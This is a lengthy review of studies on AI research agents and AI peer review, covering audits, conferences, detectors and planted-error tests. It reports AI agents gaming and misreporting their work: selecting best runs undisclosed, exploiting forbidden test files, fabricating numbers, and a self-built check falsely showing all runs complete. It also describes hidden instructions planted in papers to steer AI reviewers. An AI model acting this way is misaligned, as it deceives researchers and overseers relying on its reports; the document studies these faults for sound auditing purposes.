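The developers did not dispute the findings. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that they were "worth taking seriously" and that such systems come with warnings that humans need to oversee them. Jeff Clune said his team does not advise publishing the output as is. NDTV notes that researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step.

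A later case, from Owen's 2026 study InnovationEval, provides stronger evidence of knowing misconduct. Agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the illegitimate selection.

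### What logs and code add to an audit

Luo and colleagues also measured how much better an auditor detects the faults when it sees more than the paper. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects by the two systems, half with the fault and half without. The auditor was another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a list of warning signs for each fault. It received either the paper and task description alone, or those plus the code and the trace logs, which record step by step what the system planned, ran and discarded.

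The auditor was right 51 percent of the time when it had only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy rose most for data leakage, from 45.5 to 80 percent. For post-hoc selection it rose from 53.5 to 70 percent.

Half of the projects in this experiment were faulty, which may be far from the share among real submissions. Suppose instead that a conference receives 100 machine-written papers and 20 of them have a given fault. If $\pi$ is the share of faulty papers, $h$ the share of those that the auditor flags, and $f$ the share of sound papers that it flags by mistake, then the share of flagged papers that are really faulty is

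$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With the paper alone, $h$ was 47.0 percent and $f$ was 44.3 percent. With logs and code, they were 78.3 and 30.0 percent.

| Of 100 papers, 20 of them faulty | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty papers flagged | 9.4 | 15.7 |
| Sound papers flagged | 35.4 | 24.0 |
| Share of flagged papers that are faulty | 21% | 39% |
| Share of unflagged papers that are faulty | 19% | 7% |

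When the auditor sees only the paper, its flags are almost useless to the conference, because the flagged papers are faulty at close to the 20 percent rate found among all the papers. With logs and code, the auditor catches about 16 of the 20 faulty papers, but six in ten of its flags are still false alarms. These flags can help decide which papers a human should examine first, but they are far too unreliable to justify rejecting a paper.

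Checking a paper for several faults raises the chance of a false alarm. With access to logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged between 22 and 42 percent of sound projects, depending on the fault. If those mistakes were independent, about 77 percent of papers with none of the four faults would receive at least one flag.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The systems seldom or never produced data leakage and metric misuse on their own, so Luo and colleagues planted these faults by hand. For data leakage, they describe changing the code and the logs. If they left the paper as it was, nobody could have found the fault by reading it, and the advantage of the fuller record came partly from how the fault was planted. They also supplied the logs and the code together, so the results do not show how much each helped.

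The audit tested two systems, using models available in 2025, on a single invented machine learning task. Shah's presentation in May 2026 covered the same two systems, but other researchers have since audited newer ones.

### Newer systems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on continuing real research. Scientists, nearly all of them linked to US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished research directions, and each agent wrote a paper on every direction and submitted its code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check. Ninety did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never finished. In 23, the agent had used held-out data during development, the kind of leak that Luo and colleagues had looked for and not found.

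A paper failed the check if it missed even one condition, but newer models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

An agent's own checks can go wrong. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its schedule and then built its completeness check from that schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

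GPT-6 Astra was also the judge in this test, so it could have favoured the OpenAI agents' papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Claude passed 12 of them, compared with GPT-6 Astra's six, but it also rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest. The pass rates therefore depend heavily on the judge, but favouritism does not seem to explain OpenAI's lead.

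Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked by hand where the numbers in 18 of the submissions came from. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a quantum circuit had grown, and the only match in the files was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Software that only searched the files for each reported value accepted around nine in ten of the unsupported numbers. To catch them, an auditor has to find out which run produced each number, which requires well-labelled records.

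Logs can also show false beliefs that shaped the work but did not appear in the paper. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of agents trying to train a small language model faster. Of the results that the agents took for improvements, only 16 percent beat the best so far, yet later experiments built on 91 percent. In a chip design task, 29 percent of the supposed improvements were real, and later experiments built on 52 percent.

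Better auditors can learn more from such records. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to search an agent's log for violations and a different one to verify each finding. On 60 runs that human experts had annotated, 87 percent of the system's findings were right, and it found 83 percent of the violations the experts had identified. The 87 percent is not directly comparable with the 39 percent in the worked example, because violations were very common in these runs, which makes a flag more likely to be right.

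Siow and colleagues then applied the auditor to 300 runs by six newer agents and found violations in all but one. They had deliberately given the agents access to the test files for machine learning competitions and told them not to use the files. In 88 percent of those runs, the auditor reported that the agent had exploited test cases or gamed the scoring program. Newer agents may therefore not handle test data as properly as the two older systems did.

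A variant of the auditor, used as a gate, reads the log while the agent is working, reports violations to it, and keeps the run open until the final output has been reviewed, within a time limit. In 60 paired runs, this cut the average number of remaining violations from 14.9 to 9.4. The real improvement may be smaller, because the same model, GLM-5.3, searched for violations during the run and in the final count, and would have missed any it tends to overlook both times.

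An audit also depends on how the developers keep and release their logs. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which introduces a research system with its own method of record-keeping, gave the same auditors 50 claims from that system and 50 from each of two others. The auditors were less accurate on claims from the other two systems, and even the strongest missed errors when the evidence was hard to find in the log.

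Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems and found that 83 percent had released code. They argue that a link to the code is not enough without the data, scripts and software environment needed to rerun the result. They also want a record of every prompt, tool call and output, and of the seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). A selected transcript does not meet their standard. It would be useless for detecting post-hoc selection, because the evidence is in the runs that the system discarded.

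## AI authors and AI reviewers at the same venue

A person or language model that sees only the finished paper is likely to miss these faults. This matters more when AI systems write both the papers and the reviews, or when research agents build on each other's papers without review. Researchers have tried both arrangements, and ordinary conferences have moved partway towards the first.

### Agents4Science

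On 22 October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI ran an online conference called Agents4Science. Each paper needed an AI system as its main author, though people could be co-authors. The conference's published rules excluded papers that relied substantially on laboratory experiments done by people, and gave authors no chance to reply to reviewers. Almost two thirds of the papers were about AI and machine learning.

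Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) organised Agents4Science and describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. They received 315 papers and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers considered both kinds of review before accepting 48 papers.

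| AI reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human expert's score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini was the most generous reviewer, and its scores differed most from the experts'. The top score is 6, so if Gemini never scored a paper lower than the expert did, the experts' average was at most 3.27, which is slightly below the middle of the scale. The AI reviewers had given each of these papers an average of at least 4.

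The comparison covers only papers the AI reviewers rated highly. No expert saw the other 174, so nobody knows how many good papers the models rejected. Scores close to the human ones also don't prove that a model can tell good papers from bad, since a model that gave every paper the typical human score would do well on this measure.

The AI reviewers did find real inconsistencies within manuscripts. One noticed that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table, and all three noticed that a medical paper contradicted itself about its main result. Gemini called another paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the positive results. Checking this would have required the experiment records.

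The organisers also ran two automatic checks. One looked for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers and found them in two papers, neither of which the conference accepted. The other searched the web for every reference. It found all of them in about 44 percent of the papers and flagged at least one as possibly invented in each of the rest. Some flags may be mistaken, because a real but obscure paper can be hard to find. The check didn't test whether the real references supported the papers' claims.

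Authors reported how much of the work AI did in each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the results, and writing. In 23.3 percent of submissions, AI did at least 95 percent of the work in every stage. Among accepted papers, the figure was 14.9 percent, which Bianchi and colleagues take as a sign that better papers involved more human help. But that is about seven accepted papers, compared with the eleven expected at the overall rate, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People contributed most to the hypotheses and experimental designs, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI.

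*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later paired 247 of the submissions, and 143 papers from an automated research system called FARS, with human papers on similar problems that leading venues had accepted. The best AI reviewer tested ranked the human paper above its AI counterpart in only 68.5 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Simple measures of a paper's coherence, such as whether it compares the works it cites or gives any concrete example of its results, identified the AI paper in 85.9 percent. These measures detect weak connections between the parts of a paper, not false results.

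Using several AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of such systems, cites a panel of nine model judges that shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes. The simplest way to see how this happens is to suppose that $n$ judges make errors of the same typical size, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two. Their average is then as accurate as that of

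$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to bring this down to two. The scores at Agents4Science had an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models, but that number cannot go into the formula. Reviewers who recognise the same good papers will also agree, and separating shared insight from shared error requires knowing which papers are good.

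### AgentRxiv

Agents4Science had human experts at the end of the process. AgentRxiv, an archive for research agents, lets agents find and use each other's papers as soon as they are uploaded. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) connected the archive to Agent Laboratory, the research system that Schmidgall had co-developed. The archive represents each paper and search query as a list of numbers that captures its topic and returns the closest matches, so a false paper will rank as highly as a true one on the same topic.

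Schmidgall and Moor asked the agents to find better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test. The agents wrote 40 papers in sequence. Before each one, they read five earlier papers from the archive and five from an ordinary preprint server.

With a plain prompt, the model solved 70.2 percent of the problems. The best technique in the 40 papers, which combines several lines of reasoning according to how confident the model is in each, raised this to 78.2 percent. When the agents could not read their earlier papers, the best score stalled at 73.8 percent. Three laboratories sharing one archive reached 79.8 percent. They got to 76.2 percent after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. However, they wrote 120 papers in total and cost about $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory.

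Part of the gain may be post-hoc selection, because 78.2 percent is the best of many scores on the same problems. Suppose that all 40 techniques were no better than the plain prompt and that their errors were independent. The best would still be expected to beat the plain prompt's true accuracy by about

$$2.16\sqrt{\frac{0.702 \times 0.298}{500}} \approx 0.044,$$

or 4.4 percentage points. The gain without the archive is smaller than that, so it could be luck. The eight-point gain with the archive is harder to explain this way, and three more runs averaged 77.4 percent. The winning technique also improved GPT-4o mini's scores on three other tests, by between 2.5 and 7.7 points. It was less useful to other models. Averaged over five models, it added only one point on MATH-500 itself.

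These accuracies are credible because people checked the code and output behind them. Schmidgall and Moor found several reasons why some of the agents' papers reported results that did not match the experiment. A tool that repaired crashing programs sometimes replaced the core of the method with a placeholder. Some programs printed realistic progress messages and accuracies without running an experiment. When an agent ran out of attempts to fix its code, it usually reported this in the paper, but sometimes it made up plausible numbers. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the writing stage made the problem worse, because a model scored the drafts and probably gave higher scores to those with better results.

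### How a false result could spread

The human checks protected the figures that Schmidgall and Moor published. But an agent could read a paper in the archive as soon as it arrived, so a false result could spread like this:

1. An agent's program crashes. The repair tool replaces the failing part with a placeholder that prints an accuracy of 81 percent.
2. The agent writes several drafts, a scoring model picks the one with the most impressive result, and the agent uploads it.
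3. A second agent searches for work on the topic, finds the paper and designs a variation on its technique.
4. The variation really scores 74 percent. The second agent blames its own change, and its paper repeats the 81 percent as an established result.
5. A third agent finds both papers and treats them as two sources, although the only thing behind either figure is the placeholder.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) uses the term "replication laundering" for a process in which one AI system makes a claim, another cites it as evidence, and a later one reads it as confirmation. The amyloid belief grew through citations in much the same way, but human authors took years to write the papers, while these agents took less than an hour and a half per paper.

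Researchers have seen parts of this sequence but have not followed one result all the way through. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) found in experiments that research agents often accepted a fabricated dataset and almost never noticed anything wrong. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and found little direct evidence of AI-written papers influencing later research systems, and how often this happens is unknown.

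To stop the false result, the archive would have to collect the model's answers to all 500 problems and calculate the score with its own software. Rerunning the program before accepting the paper would not be enough, because a program that prints 81 percent will print it again. Even a score calculated by the archive could belong to a different technique than the one the paper describes, like the misplaced numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agents' papers.

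The second agent could also have repeated the first technique before changing it. This would have been cheap, since a whole paper cost about $3, but repeating an experiment on cells would have cost much more. An archive could record which results each paper depends on. Withdrawing the first paper would then put a warning on the other two, and the third agent could see that its two sources had a single origin.

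Some later platforms add AI review before work is reused. *aiXiv* (2025) and *AiraXiv* (2026) let AI systems submit papers, receive AI reviews and revise. The agents in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) share an archive and review each other's findings. Such a review might catch a table that contradicts the text, but a placeholder may not contradict anything in the paper. Review can also prompt new fabrications, as it did in Jr. AI Scientist.

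### AI text at ordinary conferences

The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, which takes papers that argue for a view about the field, required authors to write the text substantially by themselves and to use AI only for light editing. The chairs ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. NeurIPS (2026) reported that 273 of them (28.2 percent) scored 100 percent.

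Pangram divides a paper into passages of roughly 250 to 350 words and flags a passage if it puts the probability of AI text above 0.75. The score is the percentage of passages it flags. A score of 100 percent therefore means that Pangram flagged every passage, though people may still have written some of the sentences.

When the chairs used passages of about 100 words, only 2.16 percent of submissions scored 100 percent. But the detector misses more AI text when passages are shorter. When the chairs had ChatGPT write ten complete papers, all ten scored 100 percent with the standard passages and none did with the shorter ones. The true share of papers with AI text throughout could be well above 2 percent, and the test cannot determine the exact figure.

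The chairs rejected 178 papers. For another 123, they asked the authors to show that they had followed the rule. This track seems to be an extreme case. In a sample from the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, 2.1 percent of the 2026 papers scored 100 percent, up from 0.4 percent a year earlier. Authors who use AI for the prose may have done the research themselves, so these figures are weak evidence of how many papers came from an AI scientist system.

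Conferences receive AI text in reviews as well as in papers. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, November 2025) classed 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half of all reviews. In 9 percent of the submitted papers, more than half of the text was AI-generated. Emi works for the company that sells the detector.

Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews at ICLR, or about four reviews per paper. If the AI-written reviews were distributed randomly, about 61 percent of papers received at least one, and about one in 500, or 40 in all, received only AI-written reviews. By this estimate, very few ICLR papers had an entirely AI panel like the one at Agents4Science. Human area chairs also remained responsible for recommending decisions.

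AI reviewers could still make things worse if they favoured AI-assisted papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, and found no clear preference of this kind at ICLR when comparing reviews of the same paper. AI-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.24 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the same-paper restriction, the gaps were 0.25 and 0.63. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of all kinds, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak, so AI reviewers can let through bad AI papers without preferring them.

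### What detectors can and cannot show

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews of known origin. The human reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, before modern language models. The other reviews came from models that wrote new reviews of the same papers, expanded a human reviewer's main points, or polished a human review without changing its content.

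| How the review came about | Share that Pangram labelled "AI" |
|---|---|
| Human wrote it | 0% |
| Human wrote it, model polished it | 3.1% |
| Model expanded a human's main points | 92.6% |
| Model wrote it from the paper | 97–99% |

Pangram is very good at recognising text that a model wrote, but it cannot identify who judged the paper. A reviewer who read the paper carefully, noted five objections and had a model write them up will probably get the same label as one who never read it. Saha and colleagues therefore think the 21 percent figure for ICLR probably overstates the share of fully AI-generated reviews.

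Careful polishing cannot explain most of the overstatement. Even if every ICLR reviewer had written a draft and told a model to polish it while preserving the content, only about 3 percent of reviews would have received the "AI" label. When reviewers asked for polishing without telling the model to preserve the content, about a fifth of the reviews got that label, because the model often added points of its own. Most of the 21 percent are therefore probably reviews in which a model supplied much of the text. It is unknown how many of those reviewers also let the model judge the paper.

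A 3 percent error rate is far too high for punishing individuals. NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews, so if all the reviewers had used AI only for permitted polishing, Pangram would have wrongly flagged more than 2,000 reviews. Pangram can also miss AI-generated reviews that have been deliberately disguised. After a commercial paraphrasing tool rewrote some fully AI-generated reviews, Pangram labelled only 44.6 percent of them "AI", although it labelled another 48.2 percent "mixed".

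The NeurIPS chairs had a stronger case than this suggests, because a detector is less likely to be wrong about most of a paper's passages than about a single one. However, that argument assumes the detector's mistakes are independent, and an author with an unusual style might trigger the same mistake on every page. ICLR (2025) was more cautious. It used detectors only to choose which papers and reviews to examine, and promised to act only if an area chair found concrete evidence such as invented references or false claims. Such evidence shows a fault in the work itself. A detector of AI text cannot show this, because both people and AI can write correct or false papers.

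### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML, another leading machine learning conference, tested the effect of banning AI from reviewing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies. One banned all use of language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. From the papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive rules.

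The outcomes were nearly identical. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of papers under the ban and 26.5 percent under the permissive policy, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer.

In an anonymous survey after the review process ended, 165 of the 732 reviewers who had been banned from using language models (22.5 percent) said they had used one. Under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent reported a use that the rules forbade. The survey was voluntary and excluded anyone the conference had already caught, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower if reviewers who had used AI were more likely to respond.

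The ban still changed behaviour. Pangram classed 58.8 percent of a sample of reviews as human-written for the papers moved to the ban, and 37.0 percent for those left under the permissive policy. If the policy affected scores only by changing how many reviews involved AI, the average effect of AI involvement on a review's score is roughly

$$\frac{3.32 - 3.31}{0.588 - 0.370} \approx 0.05 \text{ points}.$$

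This estimate applies to reviewers who would use AI when allowed but stop when told to. Most people who reported using AI said they had used it to polish text or help them understand the paper, so the estimate does not show that a conference could replace its reviewers with models and get the same decisions. It also does not show whether the reviews were right, because Kim and colleagues measured scores, decisions and area chairs' ratings of the reviews but did not check the papers for errors.

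ICML also caught some violators without relying on writing style. It hid instructions in the papers under the ban, directing any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers chose the phrases at random from about 170,000, which put the chance of even one false accusation among some 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. They found that 398 reviewers with their own papers at the conference had broken the ban, and rejected 497 of those papers. The method flagged only about 1.5 percent of reviews under the ban, far below the rate of use in the survey, since it misses anyone who removes the phrases or asks a model for help without giving it the file.

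## AI reviewers compared with human experts and tested with planted errors

The ICML experiment did not test whether the reviews were right, but other studies have tested this in two ways. Some asked authors, editors or other models to compare AI reviews with human ones, and the AI reviews usually do well. Others put known mistakes into papers and counted how many an AI reviewer found, with results ranging from almost none to about four in five.

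### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI, a major AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. In autumn 2025 its organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built the system and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*.

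The software first converted each paper to plain text and kept the original PDF alongside it. A language model then examined the paper in five stages, looking for faults in the problem framing, presentation, experiments, technical correctness and significance. Each stage received the findings of the earlier ones. The model could run Python to test formulas or code when examining experiments and correctness, and could search the web for published work when assessing significance. It then compiled a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and mismatches with the paper, and revised it. Another automatic check looked for problems such as revealed author names, and a person inspected the more serious warnings. The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

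Biswas and colleagues then invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine measures. The largest differences were for finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). However, respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors.

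Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

The respondents chose to answer and knew which reviews came from an AI. Only 2,009 responses concerned AI reviews, so at least 91 percent of the AI reviews received no rating. Respondents may also be wrong when they credit a review with finding a technical error.

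Biswas and colleagues ran a more direct test with planted errors, which are mistakes put into a paper on purpose. They had a language model make one damaging change at a time to papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered copies. Another model judged whether each review identified the change. The table compares the full system with a single request for a review.

| Type of planted error | Found after a single request | Found by the full system |
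|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The extra stages clearly helped, but the final review left out some of their findings. The significance stage found 53 percent of the significance errors, while the final review mentioned only 45 percent. Biswas and colleagues did not give the altered papers to human reviewers, so nobody knows whether people would have found more than 64 percent. They also did not count false alarms on unaltered papers.

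### AI reviews against paid experts

AAAI needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times as many as the year before, so its human reviews may have been easy to beat. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used much better human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives university faculty comments on a draft before they send it to a journal. The service pays experts well and asks them to read the whole paper and help the author improve it. In a survey of 74 authors, 88 percent rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

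The study covered all 124 eligible papers since 2019, including statistical, mathematical and purely qualitative work, with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each paper. For the first, it had only the manuscript and the guidelines given to the human reviewers. For the second, it had instructions written for an AI reviewer and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

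GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged which review was better. It first listed the topics that mattered for each paper, using only the paper, so that neither review could influence the list. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the review pairs without knowing which review was which.

An AI judge may favor AI-written reviews because of their style. To test for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, since a fluent comment may have no basis in it.

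The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every measure, and the former editors preferred them too. None of the AI reviews cited an invented source, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. This contradicts the impression at AAAI that AI reviews contained more errors. King and Worthington's figure deserves more weight because it comes from checking the claims, and they used a newer model.

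The result is strong evidence that AI can now give authors better advice than well-paid experts do. It is weaker evidence about how well AI can decide what to publish, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the papers improved after revision.

Two studies of journal manuscripts had conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues examined 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews were AI-written. The editors preferred the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

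The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. A report can be constructive and well organised while raising fewer separate points. Early results from another study of BMJ journals, in an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, fall between the two. AI reviews matched or exceeded human ones on a few measures of quality.

### Errors planted in real papers

People who compare two reviews may not notice an error that both missed. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, avoided this problem by planting 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. All the preprints appeared after the models' training data ended.

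The planted errors were mathematical, numerical, citation-related or general, and came in three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error changed the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100. A blatant citation error reversed the conclusion of the cited paper. Each preprint had three altered copies, usually with four errors each, and a clean copy for counting false alarms.

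Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve reviewing systems, including their own, Skepthical, which must retrieve cited papers, run code on numerical claims and use algebra software on equations. Three general models each received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
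|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found at least five times as many errors as Gemini, so a conference that says only that it uses "an AI reviewer" tells authors very little. Two small models trained for reviewing found less than 3 percent of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on. One of them was trained on about 79,000 real reviews.

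Skepthical's advantage in astrophysics came partly from finding citation errors. It found 47 percent of them, and no other system found more than 27 percent. Claude Code, a coding agent with nearly the same instructions, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models' knowledge of the literature seems better, requiring retrieval brought no clear benefit. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 alone also reached 68.9 percent in astrophysics and 76.1 percent in machine learning, almost level with Skepthical.

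In the copies without planted errors, fewer than 10 percent of most systems' criticisms were clearly wrong. Skepthical made 106 criticisms of the astrophysics papers without planted errors, of which about three were clearly false. Mathematical criticisms were false much more often, at 30 percent in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module classified the mathematical criticisms as right or wrong, which may have favoured Skepthical. Language models made most of the other judgments, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

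### Missing information and figures

All of these errors add something wrong to a paper, but reviewers have more trouble when something is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak made it harder by also deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the authors had calculated their main measure.

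GPT-5.5, the best of eleven systems, found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the worst, a commercial tool, found 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of preregistration (a plan filed before the study). None of the systems' reviews raised the possibility of unreported measures. This weakness matters for machine-written papers because an AI that selects its results post hoc also leaves out the runs it discarded.

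GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and found 71 errors. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right, so the test does not show how much of an author's time they would waste.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on 165 ICLR submissions. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers by altering statements so that each conflicted with other text, a table or a figure in the same paper. The models found only 12.1 percent of the errors, and 22.2 percent when explicitly instructed to cross-check the paper.

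Supplying the figures made detection worse and raised the scores. Neither model reliably caught a false description by checking it against the figure. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews still described figures they had not seen.

The models' scores were nearly useless for separating good papers from bad. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear acceptances 6.8. Both models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2 when they received only the text.

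Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large are much older and weaker than GPT-5.5, so the 12.1 percent figure is little evidence of how the best current reviewers would perform. A conference that chose its model carelessly could still get a similar result, and might not notice because the reviews were well-formed, with itemised strengths and weaknesses.

### Scores that barely respond to errors

An AI reviewer may mention a wrong number without lowering its score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in each paper so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the scores hardly fell. Deleting the numbers lowered the scores even less. *PaperAnchor* treats the quotations as proof that the reviewers can detect the errors. This is too generous, because the count includes reviews that merely repeated a wrong value in their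 summary. Whether or not the reviewers noticed the errors, their scores would be a poor basis for deciding which papers to accept. Jiang and colleagues found that AI reviewers have given acceptance-level scores to papers with invented results.

Some AI models score papers much higher than others. Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts. Humans accepted about 67 percent, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted a similar share, but the other four models accepted more than 98 percent. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. The strictest gave an average rating of 3.95, and the most generous gave 8.43.

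A conference can correct for a model that scores papers too highly by raising the cut-off, as the developers of The AI Scientist did, but this works only if the model ranks papers well. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested models' ranking on 300 ICLR papers with similar topics. The conference had rejected a third of them, accepted a third as posters, and chosen a third for the more prestigious talks.

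GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, with medians two points apart. None scored talks significantly higher than posters, although the human reviewers did. This comparison favours the humans because their scores had influenced the conference's decisions, and the talks may not have been better papers than the posters.

### Reviewing the same paper ten times

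An AI reviewer can give different scores when it reads the same paper twice. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study led by Zongrui Yang. The team generated nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 ICLR papers, repeating each evaluation ten times. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5 percent of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30 percent. For at least 91.5 percent of papers, a model's ten scores were within one point of each other.

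Voss considers even a change from 6 to 7 a failure at "the most basic task". That is too harsh, because requiring ten identical scores is a demanding test. If every run on every paper had a 94.5 percent chance of giving that paper's usual score, all ten would match only about 57 percent of the time ($0.945^{10} \approx 0.57$).

Human reviewers vary far more. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) calculates how much of the variation in ICLR scores came from differences between papers, as opposed to differences between reviewers of the same paper. In 2024 and 2025 the share was only 16 to 19 percent for soundness and for contribution. If $\rho$ is this share for a single reviewer, the corresponding share for an average of $k$ reviewers is

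$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

For four reviewers, this gives between 43 and 49 percent, so even the average score from a normal ICLR panel depends at least as much on who reviewed the paper as on the paper itself.

A consistent score can still be wrong. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, two reviews of a paper by the same AI reviewer differed by less than one point on average, but the average ratings of different AI reviewers were up to 4.5 points apart. An author's prospects would depend much more on which model the conference chose than on random variation between runs.

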